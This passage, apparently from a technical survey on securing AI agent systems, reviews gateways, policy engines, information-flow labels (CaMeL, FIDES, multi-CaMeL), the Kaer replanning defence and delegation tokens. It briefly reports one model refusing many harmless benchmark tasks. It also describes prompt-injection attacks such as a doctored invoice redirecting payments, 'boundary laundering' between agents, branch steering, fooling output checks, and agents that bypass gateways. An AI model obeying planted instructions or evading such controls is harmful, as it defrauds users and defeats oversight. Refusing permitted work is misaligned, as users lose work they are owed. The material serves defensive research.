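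Microsoft's Agent 365, generally available since May 2026, puts more emphasis on the registry. Microsoft's *Agent registry convergence* describes a single inventory of all agents in an organisation. Each agent can have its own identity, and administrators can limit its access and monitor its activity. Microsoft (2026) also offers Agent 365 for agents built by its partners. A preview feature imports lists of agents from AWS and Google Cloud, but according to Microsoft, Agent 365 could not yet start, stop or delete those agents at launch.

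These descriptions come from the products' makers, and a company would have to attack its own installation to learn how much protection the products give.

### Going around the gateway

An agent that can run code may be able to bypass the gateway. Kaptein and colleagues therefore assume that the surrounding system sends every action through the policy engine, because the engine can't guarantee this itself. Microsoft warns about agents that employees install on their own computers, possibly without the company's knowledge. These agents can read files and run code without using any managed cloud service.

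The network limits described above close part of this gap. The bank connection should accept requests only from the gateway, and the gateway should hold the bank credentials. General-purpose tools remain a problem even when their calls go through the gateway, because software often can't predict what a script will do. Tiffany and colleagues removed the general Python tool from their longer tasks, and LeanGuard refuses commands whose effects it can't model. A tester should try to reach the bank from every sandbox, using scripts as well as the approved tools.

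### Policies that are too loose

Most of the attacks that Sapien's policies allowed involved what an agent writes, such as a false statement in a report. Others succeeded because the policy left out a restriction. In one case, the policy restricted which payment the agent could edit but not the new recipient, which made the invoice fraud possible.

AWS's analysis software can find some mistakes before a policy takes effect. For example, it detects a rule that allows everything because it applies to orders of "at least 100 or fewer than 100" units. It can also show that an edit makes a policy more permissive. But it would not detect that a valid payment rule ought to mention the recipient, because that depends on what the company wants to prevent.

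Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new policy in a mode that records its decisions without enforcing them, and AWS offers such a mode. This trial shows which legitimate payments the policy would block. It is less likely to show what the policy would wrongly allow, unless testers also send attacks through it. The old policy should stay in force during the trial because the new one isn't yet blocking anything.

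### Delay and approval fatigue

Checking a fixed rule takes little time. In Sapien, each step's check took less than a millisecond, and intercepting and logging a call added about 15 to 45 milliseconds. Writing a policy for each task took an average of 148 seconds on Toolathlon, where tasks took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it. On the short AgentDojo tasks, Sapien raised the average completion time from 12–62 seconds to 66–144 seconds, depending on the model. A permanent policy for supplier payments would avoid most of that delay.

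Asking a person to approve actions is slower and may not be safer. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, warn that a workflow with five agents can turn one operation into five approval requests, so people start to approve without looking. A short description such as "Update customer record" may hide a direct change to a live database. Some systems approve a request automatically if nobody answers, so an attacker can submit one when reviewers are away, such as on a Friday evening. Nguyen and colleagues compiled these threats with the help of generative AI and did not measure how often they occur, but the threats are consistent with the Microsoft red team's success in bypassing human approval.

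An approval can also cover more than the person intended. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examines 17 security advisories, all since fixed, from three deployed products. In 12 of them, the action went beyond what the approval covered. In the other five, the approval stayed in effect after a change, such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy. The proposed remedy is to check the authority again when the action takes effect.

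For the accounts assistant, this suggests asking a person only about exceptions, such as a new account number. The request should show the old and new numbers and where the new one came from, and the system should refuse the action if nobody answers in time. *SARC* (2026) adds a queue ordered partly by how long each action can still be reversed, which would put a bank transfer ahead of a draft email.

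### When an attacker controls the control plane

An attacker who takes over the decision point can approve any payment, and one who can edit the policy store can do the same with a rule that looks official. An attacker who controls the registry can add an agent, and one who controls the log can remove the evidence. The log may also contain the private data that the system was meant to protect.

No agent should be able to change the policies that govern it. A company can require two people to approve each policy change and keep a copy of the log on a system that the control plane's administrators can't alter. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) proposes anchoring the records in a ledger that others can verify. A daily transfer limit at the bank would also cap the loss if all the company's own controls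 failed.

An attacker who only wants to stop the work can crash a control plane that fails closed, which halts every payment. Failing open would let agents act without checks. Kaptein and colleagues consider failing closed the only acceptable default where regulation requires control, and they call for backup systems to make a halt less likely.

### Central or distributed enforcement

A central engine can consider the actions of different agents together, as the rules about advisers and traders require. It also gives the company one place to change a policy and one log to examine. AWS argues that checks scattered through the code of many tools are hard to audit. But one fault or bad rule in a central engine can affect every agent.

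Checks beside each agent can keep working when the central engine is unavailable, and they can use details that only the local system has. They should run outside the agent's program, because an agent that can write code may be able to disable checks that run there. Checks at each tool also cover agents that bypass the gateway. NVIDIA recommends network limits at every boundary an agent touches, and *KedgeFlow* keeps a check at the resource for a similar reason.

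The two approaches work together if the company writes its policies centrally and enforces them in several places, but local copies can be out of date. If a local check refreshes its rules every five minutes, an agent suspended at 10:00 may still be able to act until 10:05. That delay may be acceptable for reading invoices, but for payments the local check should query the central engine every time and block the payment if it gets no response.

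## Keeping untrusted text from steering the plan

A gateway can refuse a payment to an account that is not on file. Most of what agents do can't be checked this way, because a company keeps no list of correct summaries or web addresses. Several designs therefore rely on a more general rule that data from outside may fill in a plan but may not change it. In the invoice example, the invoice may supply a total and a list of goods, but it may not add a visit to a web page that the employee never asked for.

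### One model plans and another reads

The simplest version is the dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. It splits an agent into two models (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). A privileged model reads the user's request and chooses the actions without ever seeing outside text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. Suppose the employee asks the agent to summarize the invoice and send the summary to her manager. The privileged model plans to open the invoice, get a summary and send it, referring to the summary only by a name such as "summary_1". A hidden line in the invoice might spoil the summary, but it can't add a step to the plan.

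*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes a gap in this pattern, which protects the choice of actions but not the data that passes through them. If the plan is to pay the account given in the invoice, an attacker only has to change the account number. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, closes the gap by recording where each value came from:

1. The privileged model reads the employee's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the whole plan as a short Python program.
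2. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and stores each result in a variable. The privileged model doesn't see the results.
3. When the program needs a fact from free text, such as the total on the invoice, the quarantined model extracts it and the interpreter stores that too.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies it.

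In the invoice example, the privileged model would write its program before anyone opened the invoice, so the program would not include a visit to the attacker's page. If the program took the account number from the invoice, the tag would show this and a policy could deny the payment.

### Labels and how they combine

FIDES, a Microsoft design, makes the tags more systematic. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data a trust label and a secrecy label. The trust label is T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and the secrecy label is the set of people who may read the data. When a value depends on several others, it gets the strictest combination of their labels, written ⊔:

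T ⊔ U = U

{Ann, Bob, Cem} ⊔ {Bob, Cem, Dee} = {Bob, Cem}

A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted, and only people allowed to read every input may read the result. These rules also apply to a model's output. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input influenced its output, so once a planner has read one untrusted email, all its later decisions are untrusted.

Two policies use these labels. The first allows an action with serious consequences only if the decision to take it and the arguments that matter are all trusted. The second allows data to leave only if every recipient may read it. This limits what a prompt injection can leak, but doesn't stop the injection itself.

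FIDES hides a tool's result in a variable only if showing it would make the planner's label stricter. Unlike CaMeL's planner, FIDES's planner works step by step and can open a variable when necessary, but it is then barred from some later actions. A less restrictive option is to ask the quarantined model for a limited answer, such as yes or no. FIDES records the answer's type in the label, and a policy may accept an untrusted yes or no because one bit is too little to carry a planted instruction.

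The table applies these labels to the invoice. It assumes that only staff can edit the orders and the supplier file.

| Value | Depends on | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount ordered, £4,200 | Company's order | Trusted | Accounts staff, supplier |
| Account on file | Supplier file | Trusted | Accounts staff, supplier |
| Text of the invoice | Supplier's email | Untrusted | Accounts staff, supplier |
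| New account number | Attacker's web page | Untrusted | Anyone |
| Whether invoice and order match | Invoice, order | Untrusted, yes or no only | Accounts staff, supplier |
| Payment record with new account | Order, web page | Untrusted | Accounts staff, supplier |

The payments tool would refuse the last record because its account number is untrusted, no matter how many agents had handled it. The tool could still pay £4,200 to the account on file. The invoice affects that payment only through the yes-or-no answer, so an attacker who controls the invoice could release or block a payment to the real supplier but not redirect it.

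Labels are reliable only if each value's first label is correct. If the coder has saved the false account number in the supplier file, and the system labels everything in that file as trusted, the system loses the record of where the number came from and treats it as trusted. FIDES's formal model carries labels into stored data, but the version that Costa and colleagues tested assigned labels when tools read the data. They labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in their benchmark targeted it, but a company doesn't have such a list of its attackers' targets.

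### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, which cover office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The checks therefore provided the security, and FIDES's method of hiding data in variables mainly helped the agent complete tasks with the checks on. In banking, the ordinary agent completed 98.8% of tasks without checks and 37.5% with them, while FIDES completed 52.5% with them. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

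Travel was an exception, with 41% for FIDES and 73% for the ordinary agent under the same checks, because many travel tools were allowed to act on untrusted data. Averaged over all tasks, a better model widened FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under the checks, from 8% with GPT-4o to 16% with the reasoning model o1.

Those 2025 figures for how much labels reduce an agent's usefulness are out of date. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces Prudentia, a planner built on FIDES. Prudentia has access to the labels and policies, so it can look for a plan that complies instead of running into refusals. Using o3-mini and no human help, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%. An ordinary agent that must ask a person before every consequential action completed only 24.3% without asking. Kolluri and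 colleagues consider that agent the fair comparison. This seems right for bank payments, which a company would probably have people approve anyway, but less so for work that it would otherwise let an agent do alone.

Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data, which then counts as trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many human decisions as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 over the whole benchmark) and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). But endorsement would be risky for the doctored invoice. The employee wouldn't see the extra line, which is white on white, and her approval would make it trusted. Kolluri and colleagues leave designing a safer approval screen to future work.

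AgentDojo's attacks do not adapt to the defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models, using a language model to rewrite the attacks based on which ones had worked. PIGuard, a filter that detects injected text, had stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of the rewritten ones. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of the five models.

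Ma and colleagues also found that the wording of the user's request affects how often attacks succeed. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, rewritten attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user specified the action and all its details, and in 54.2% when the user left the action to outside content, as in "do everything on my to-do list". "Pay the attached invoice" falls in between, since it names the action but leaves details to the file. A company could reduce its risk, with or without labels, by having the employee enter the supplier and the order number.

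### From one agent's data to another's instruction

CaMeL protects a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found a way around it when they put it in every agent of a small team. They asked the orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of some job applications over Slack. A database agent fetched the applications, which contained a planted request to email them to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator kept this text in variables, so their plans didn't change. The orchestrator's program then inserted the summary into its message to a notification agent. That agent treated the message as the user's instruction, so its privileged model read the planted request and added a step that emailed the applications to the attacker.

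Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also prove that in any hierarchy with at least two agents and one untrusted source, some user request breaks the protection, assuming the agents are flexible enough to make the calls described here, as most useful ones are. If an agent can read an untrusted source and then call a second agent with a message that includes what it read, the second agent's plan depends on untrusted text. If the agent that reads the source has no agents below it, its parent can call it twice and put the first answer into the second request, with the same result.

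Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction, which the receiving agent's privileged model may read, and data, which travels in variables that the model can't see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and each variable keeps its tags when it moves to another agent. For example, the orchestrator could tell the payments agent to pay the account in the attached record, but it couldn't copy the record into the instruction.

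To measure the downside, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. The table shows results for four of them. "Separate" means each agent runs CaMeL by itself.

| Model | Attacks succeeding: none / separate / multi-CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed: none / separate / multi-CaMeL |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 86.6% / 73.2% / 66.0% |
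| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 69.1% / 53.6% / 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% / 0.5% / 0.0% | 78.4% / 38.1% / 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% / 0.4% / 0.0% | 76.3% / 42.3% / 26.8% |

Averaged over the five models, the attack success rate fell from 12.9% with no CaMeL to 0.2% with separate CaMeL and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The drop from 0.2% to 0.0% represents only about nine attacks, all on the two older models. All of them used boundary laundering, and the way the interpreter works explains why multi-CaMeL stopped them. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so adding it lowered task completion by about 21 percentage points with no measured security gain on this benchmark. But the benchmark's attacks were fixed, and Yin and colleagues' trained attacker succeeded against the later GPT-5.6-Terra in many cases.

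Claude Fable 5's completion rates are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark looks like a security test. On the 45 tasks it didn't refuse, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version. Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that stronger models handle the restrictions better. The comparison with GPT-4.1 supports this, but the trend is uneven. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score by only 8 points and Claude Fable 5's by about 20.

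### What false data can still do

Outside data can still decide which branch of a finished plan an agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this "branch steering" and demonstrates it with fake buttons that mislead the model reading the screen. If the invoice program included the line "if the supplier has changed banks, use the new account", the attacker would only need to make that condition evaluate to true.

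One defence is to settle security-critical values in advance. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a design in which the planner asks the user for any such value that no authorised source can supply, and each branch has its own list of permitted tools and destinations. The employee would have to give the new account number before the agent opened the invoice.

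CaMeL's labels can also miss this kind of influence. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Garby and colleagues found a value may keep a trusted label even when an untrusted condition decided it. Suppose the supplier has two accounts on file and the invoice determines which one the program picks. Both account numbers are trusted, so the choice may look trusted too. Multi-CaMeL uses the same interpreter and has the same flaw, so its guarantee holds for the design but not fully for the current software.

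### Why orchestrators replan

When CaMeL and multi-CaMeL lost a task, it was usually because the plan was complete before the agent had seen any data. An ordinary agent that finds an invoice in an unreadable format can look for a converter, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already provides for that case. In some runs, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested dates returned data for nearby ones, and the calling agent's program continued as if the dates matched.

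Many orchestrators therefore start with a rough plan and revise it when a step fails. The agent that failed usually has the most information about the cause, so the orchestrator reads its explanation. This brings outside text back to the planning model, which is how the fake error messages in Triedman and colleagues' experiments worked.

*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier defence against this, ControlValve. Before a task begins, ControlValve derives a grammar of which agents may act in which order, and a language model writes rules for the instructions each agent may receive. If a step breaks the rules, ControlValve picks another agent that the grammar allows, so it can't bring in one that nobody expected to need. A grammar wide enough to cover every possible failure would allow almost anything. If the grammar were instead rewritten during the task from what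 the agents report, a malicious report could change the policy.

### Repairing a plan without reading the explanation

Mallick and colleagues propose an alternative called Kaer. Its orchestrator starts with a minimal plan, a sequence of steps that each specify one agent, its instruction, the earlier outputs it needs and the capabilities it may use. A gateway blocks any tool or model outside those capabilities. When a step fails, the agent must pick one or more conditions from a fixed list instead of explaining the failure to the planner in its own words. The planner receives each condition as a template with suggested repairs. The list has 13 conditions, one of which (no reply in time) only the gateway can record. The table shows four of the 13.

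| Reported condition | Meaning | First repairs suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Access denied | A source refused the request and retrying won't help | Name another route, or change the step's capabilities |
| Capability not granted | The step needs something the agent may not do | Grant the capability, or reassign the step |
| Input lacks required datum | The agent read the input, but a needed value is missing | Insert a step that supplies the value |
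| Information not found | The agent searched its sources without success | Narrow the search or name a different source |

The planner can change the plan only through seven operators. It can rerun a step, reword its instruction, change its capabilities, give it to another agent, insert a step, remove one, or change which earlier outputs a step receives. Ordinary software applies the operators, and completed steps stay as they are.

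The orchestrator then checks the whole revised plan. Each step may use only capabilities that its agent offers and the user has allowed for the task. A step's output may go only to agents that the producing agent's policy permits, and every step except the last must provide input to a later step. If a repair needs a capability the user hasn't allowed, the user must authorise it. A fixed limit on repairs prevents a malicious agent from triggering them endlessly by failing repeatedly.

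The list works much like FIDES's yes-or-no answers. With 12 conditions to choose from, an agent can send at most 4,095 different reports (2^12 − 1), none of which can contain a web address. The planner also never sees the output of successful steps. An agent can write a progress report in its own words, but only that agent receives it, and only if it retries the step.

If the file reader reports that the invoice lacks an account number, the planner inserts a step to find one. It would probably choose the supplier file, since nothing in its input has mentioned the attacker's page. The attacker does better if the file reader reports success, because the invoice text, including the hidden line, then goes to the next agent as ordinary output, which Kaer doesn't examine.

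### The Cintra benchmark

Existing benchmarks rarely require replanning, so Mallick and colleagues built Cintra, which does. Each of its 14 tasks has an obstacle that the request doesn't mention, such as a broken document reader or a figure that appears only on a company's investor page. Cintra also has 14 goals for an attacker who controls the agent that reads files. These include running a planted script, locking a database and ending the task early. Each system made five attempts at every task without an attack (70 runs) and five at each of 164 combinations of task and attacker goal (820 runs).

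They compared Kaer with ControlValve and with Magentic-One, an undefended system whose orchestrator reads every reply. They also tested a version of Kaer that let failed agents explain the failure in free text.

| System | GPT-5.6-Sol: attacks blocked / tasks completed | GPT-5.6-Terra: attacks blocked / tasks completed | DeepSeek-v4-Pro: attacks blocked / tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kaer | 92.3% / 64.3% | 88.0% / 65.7% | 79.9% / 41.4% |
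| Kaer with free text | 75.7% / 74.3% | 76.3% / 60.0% | 72.3% / 51.4% |
| ControlValve | 69.8% / 54.3% | 80.4% / 34.3% | 78.7% / 54.3% |
| Magentic-One | 35.0% / 91.4% | 47.8% / 78.6% | 50.1% / 84.3% |

Kaer blocked the most attacks on all three models, but on DeepSeek-v4-Pro it led ControlValve by only about one percentage point and completed fewer tasks. Its lead in completed tasks on GPT-5.6-Sol was also small, at 45 runs against 38. The 70 runs are repeats of only 14 tasks, and Kaer solved the same eight tasks on both GPT-5.6 models. A different selection of tasks could change the ranking.

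Comparing Kaer with its free-text version gives the clearest evidence that the fixed list matters, because the two versions are otherwise identical. When Mallick and colleagues made the malicious agent always report failure, Kaer had its lowest attack success rate on every model. In the same test, the free-text version let through about twice as many attacks on the two GPT-5.6 models as it did when the agent always reported success.

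The list also accounts for many of Kaer's failures. On most of the six tasks it usually failed, the planner needed specific information that no template can express, such as where the data was. Magentic-One got this information by reading the agents' replies, which also exposed it to the attacks.

The overall rates combine goals with very different results. On GPT-5.6-Sol, attempts to end the task early succeeded in 59% of runs against ControlValve and in none against Kaer. Attempts to lock the database succeeded in 20% of runs against Kaer and 5% against ControlValve, whose rules check the instructions that agents receive. Some of Kaer's failures may be less serious than they sound. One goal was to get a step reassigned to a particular agent, and an attack counted as a success even if that agent was the obvious replacement and did the work properly.

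### Checking outputs as well as failures

Most of the attacks that succeeded against Kaer came through steps that reported success. In some, a later agent obeyed an instruction in the step's output, and in others the malicious agent did nothing and answered "Done".

Mallick and colleagues therefore added a check in which a language model compares the output of each reported success with the instruction, the user's task and the earlier outputs that the step used. If the output falls short, the check changes the reported success to a failure and picks conditions from the same fixed list. The share of attacks blocked rose from 86.6% to 96.8% on GPT-5.6-Sol and from 87.0% to 96.8% on GPT-5.6-Terra.

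The starting figures are lower than the 92.3% and 88.0% in the table because the test of the check used a stronger attack. In the main experiment, the malicious agent chose whether to report success or failure. In this test it had to report success every time, which works better against Kaer on these two models. The check adds about ten points on GPT-5.6-Sol when measured from the lower starting figure, though comparing with the table would suggest only four or five.

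The check made little difference to the number of tasks completed on the GPT-5.6 models. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, whose agents often reported success after making mistakes, it raised the number from 29 to 38 out of 70 runs, the same as ControlValve.

An attacker could write text that gets the check to accept a bad output, and NVIDIA's testers regularly got past such judges. Kaer limits the damage because a fooled check can only accept the output, as Kaer would have done anyway, or report a condition that the agent could have reported itself. But Cintra's planted instructions are written for the orchestrator and the other agents, and the 96.8% would probably fall if an attacker wrote them to fool the check as well.

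### What stays exposed

Kaer doesn't guarantee that an output is true. If the file reader returns a plausible but false total, the check may have nothing to compare it with. Labels would at least mark the total as untrusted, so the two approaches could complement each other. Mallick and colleagues did not test them together.

An agent can also misuse a tool it is allowed to use. Kaer's gateway checks which tool an agent calls but not the arguments, so the company would still need a payment policy like the one in the previous section.

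A malicious agent can exploit the repair process by repeatedly reporting that an input is missing, which may get the planner to send it the outputs of other steps. Mallick and colleagues say that Kaer limits this attack but doesn't prevent it. The agent receives only outputs that the other agents' policies allow it to have, and each report uses up part of the repair budget. If the accounts office had set those policies loosely, the file reader could collect supplier records it didn't need for the invoice.

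All these designs trust some components completely. Kaer trusts the orchestrator, its planner, the agent registry, the policies, and the servers that provide tools and models. CaMeL and FIDES trust the user, the planner and the tools, so they don't protect against a tampered tool description. Multi-CaMeL also needs its interpreter to run every agent. A web reader rented from a vendor may run on the vendor's software, which could drop the labels or add false ones. The company would therefore have to treat everything the reader returns as untrusted.

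## Identity, delegation and reputation between agents

A company that rents its web reader from a vendor can treat everything the reader returns as untrusted, but it still needs to know that a reply came from that reader. Similarly, the gateway in front of the bank must be able to check whom the payments agent is acting for. Programs make these checks using credentials, pieces of data that another program can verify, usually through a digital signature. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Fernández-Fernández, 2026) separates three problems: tying a credential to an agent, to the request that someone authorised, and to what the software then runs. A credential can solve one of these problems without solving the others.

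### Which program is calling

SPIFFE is an open standard that gives every running program, or workload, its own identity. A company server checks where the program is running and issues it a short-lived certificate, which the software renews automatically. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix among SPIFFE's production users. In the accounts assistant, the gateway could use these certificates to distinguish the payments agent from a script in the coder's sandbox.

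An agent's certificate doesn't show whose request the agent is carrying out, a gap that *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also identifies. A payments agent presents the same certificate whether it is acting for a trainee or for the finance director. The certificate also stays valid after a prompt injection, because the attacker has changed what the agent reads, not its program.

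Frameworks often run several agents inside one program, where they would share a certificate. *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) proposes identifying each agent by a hash of its prompt, tools and settings, much like the fingerprint in Kaptein and colleagues' registry. A changed hash would reveal that someone had rewritten the agent's standing instructions, but this check would not catch the doctored invoice, because the invoice fills a slot in the prompt that is supposed to change on every run. Goswami acknowledges that such substitutions are hard to distinguish from injections.

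Orchestrators also create agents for a single task, and Prakash considers SPIFFE too slow and heavy for them. Under his protocol, such an agent can use its own public key as its name, so nobody has to issue a certificate. A recipient can then tell that two messages came from the same agent, but learns who is responsible for the agent only if a known party signs a delegation to that key.

### What a signed agent card shows

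In A2A, a client reads an agent's card before it has any reason to trust the agent. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent framework AG2, explains that someone who altered the card in transit could send the client's calls to another host, remove a login requirement or advertise abilities the agent lacks.

A2A 1.0 lets publishers sign their agent cards, though signing and verifying are both optional. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, the publisher first puts the card into a standard form, with a fixed order and spacing, so that the same content always produces the same bytes. The signature identifies the key needed to verify it and includes the web address where the client can fetch that key. A client that accepts any address gains no protection, because an attacker can supply a false card and a matching key. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's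 blog post, therefore recommends deciding in advance which signers to accept, how to obtain their keys and what to do when a signer withdraws one.

Even a properly checked card contains only the publisher's own claims. A vendor can sign a card that describes its web reader as careful, then replace the model behind it without changing the card.

### On whose behalf

OAuth is the standard behind requests such as "allow this app to read your calendar". An authorisation server gives the app a token listing the permitted kinds of action, called scopes, so the user never gives the app a password. According to *AI Identity* (2026), companies that use OAuth for agents without changing it either let the agent reuse an employee's token, so that a service such as a bank can't tell the agent from the employee, or give the agent a broad, permanent key.

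*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) specifies how a program can swap one token for another. To obtain an "on-behalf-of" token, the payments agent sends the authorisation server its own credential and the employee's token. The server returns a new token that names the employee in one field (`sub`) and the agent in another (`act`, for actor). The gateway can then apply the employee's approval limit as well as the rules for the agent, which would stop an employee from using the assistant to pay an invoice above her limit.

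When the orchestrator exchanges the token first and the payments agent second, the new token can identify both, with one `act` field nested inside the other. These nested fields are a weak record of the chain, so Prakash goes too far in writing that token exchange keeps none. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* explains that the steps are not individually signed, so an attacker with two genuine tokens could combine their steps into a chain that never happened. The authorisation server normally signs the token as a whole, so the attacker would also have to get a server to sign the spliced version. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) propose six formats for the chain, some of them verifiable, in the draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*.

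Scopes are also coarse. A scope called "make payments" covers every supplier, and an agent has to request a narrower token from the authorisation server to delegate only some of its permissions.

### Permissions that can only shrink

A macaroon is a token that its holder can restrict without contacting the server that issued it. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, built it from HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work out the key from the code. The issuer signs an identifier with its secret key K, and each restriction, called a caveat, is then signed with the previous signature as the key:

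s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, caveat 1)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, caveat 2), and so on.

Suppose the gateway in front of the bank issues a macaroon for the paper invoice, and the macaroon then passes through three agents. Each agent forwards the full list of caveats but only the newest signature.

| Who adds the caveat | Caveat | New signature |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Pay only accounts on file, up to £5,000 | s₁ |
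| Orchestrator | Pay only the paper supplier, and only if the payments agent presents this token | s₂ |
| Coder | Pay exactly £4,200, for this order | s₃ |
| Payments agent | Valid for the next 60 seconds | s₄ |

The payments agent sends the gateway the identifier, the four caveats and s₄. The gateway holds K, so it can recompute the chain and compare the result with s₄. It then checks every caveat against the requested payment.

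An attacker who controls the payments agent can't remove the coder's caveat, because that would require a signature computed from s₂. The agent has only received s₃ and can't compute s₂ from it. Adding a caveat that says "pay up to £1 million" doesn't help, because all the caveats must hold at once. The coder can't use the token itself, because the orchestrator's caveat requires the payments agent's identity. Without that caveat, anyone with a copy could use the token.

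In the original fraud, the coder would have added a caveat naming the attacker's account. That account isn't on file, so no payment could satisfy both this caveat and the gateway's, and the gateway would refuse. But if the gateway's only caveat had been a £5,000 limit, the coder's caveat would have been a valid restriction. Whoever issues the first token therefore has to exclude harmful uses, because later caveats can reduce an agent's authority and still direct a payment to the wrong account.

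The orchestrator could also give the same £4,200 permission to two agents, and each copy would pass the check. The gateway still has to record that it has paid the order to avoid paying it twice.

A caveat can also require fresh proof from a third party. For example, the gateway could add a caveat requiring the company's approval service to confirm any payment above £1,000, whichever agent holds the token.

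The main drawback of macaroons is that checking one requires the secret key, so anyone who can check tokens can also forge them. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures. Anyone with the issuer's public key can verify a Biscuit token but can't create one, which suits a chain that several departments or companies must check. Prakash built on Biscuit and measured an extra 340 to 380 bytes per handover, with verification in under a millisecond even after five handovers. His implementation rejected all 600 attempts to break its rules. Those attempts tested the token format, so the result doesn't show what an attacker might persuade an agent to do with a genuine token.

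### Eight requirements and nine standards

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined how well existing standards and frameworks handle delegation if an attacker controls everything an agent's model outputs. A system passes if the agent still can't exceed its delegated authority. They considered four threats: an agent misusing its legitimate authority, a stolen token, an injection that gains extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent with more access than its task needs. From these they derived eight requirements and compared them with nine standards.

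| Requirement | Standards that fully provide it |
|---|---|
| Authority traceable to a person | Token Exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
| Each handover can only narrow authority | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Token works only for its holder | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Short lifetime | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, Token Exchange, SPIFFE, MCP authorisation |
| Automatic replacement of keys | SPIFFE |
| Revocation that reaches every checkpoint promptly | None |
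| Complete, tamper-evident log | None |
| Decision made outside the model | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit |

Mutual TLS and DPoP can each make a token useless without a matching private key, and OpenID Connect is a standard for signing in. The researchers based the ratings on their own reading of the specifications. The rating in the last row also depends on the installation, because a company can use these standards and still let the model decide.

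No single standard covers the whole list. Dantuluri and Sundi also found no standard way to combine the existing ones so that each handover produces a short-lived token that is narrower than the last, tied to the receiving agent and checked outside the model.

Dantuluri and Sundi then assessed four widely used systems. They ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's specification. By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements and were open to all four threats. None of the three claims to be an authorisation system, so this result describes what developers get if they add no controls of their own. MCP's July 2026 authorisation rules did better, mainly because each token is short-lived and valid for only one named server, but they don't narrow authority or record its origin when one agent delegates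 to another. The paper's two tables are inconsistent on how far MCP covers key replacement, revocation and logging.

Many deployed systems fall short even of what the standards offer. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a 2026 survey by Zhou and colleagues, which found that over 40% of 7,973 live MCP servers exposed tools without any authentication. All 119 OAuth-enabled servers that Zhou and colleagues tested had at least one flaw.

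Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker of about 160 lines of code that issues a new, narrower token at every handover. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when the agents shared one token. This difference is largely a result of the set-up, because the simulation gave each sub-agent a tiny task and the shared token covered everything. The more useful findings are that a check took about 2.6 microseconds and that a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity. The tests did not include a live model, and both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind.

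The broker stopped misuse of legitimate authority only when it went beyond the delegated task. If the task permits payment to any account, the invoice fraud falls within the task and the broker would not stop it.

### Tying a token to what the user asked for

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarize some records. Planted text then leads the agent to export them, which its credential also allows. The paper proposes a certificate, derived from the user's request, that can only narrow the agent's existing permissions. Google's Sapien similarly writes a policy for each task. Other proposals put the purpose into the token. *SentinelAgent* (2026) adds a statement of intent and a hash of the previous token, and Yakung's *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (2026) adds a hash of the person's original instruction. *HDP* (2026)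 keeps a signed record of what a person delegated and leaves enforcement to other software.

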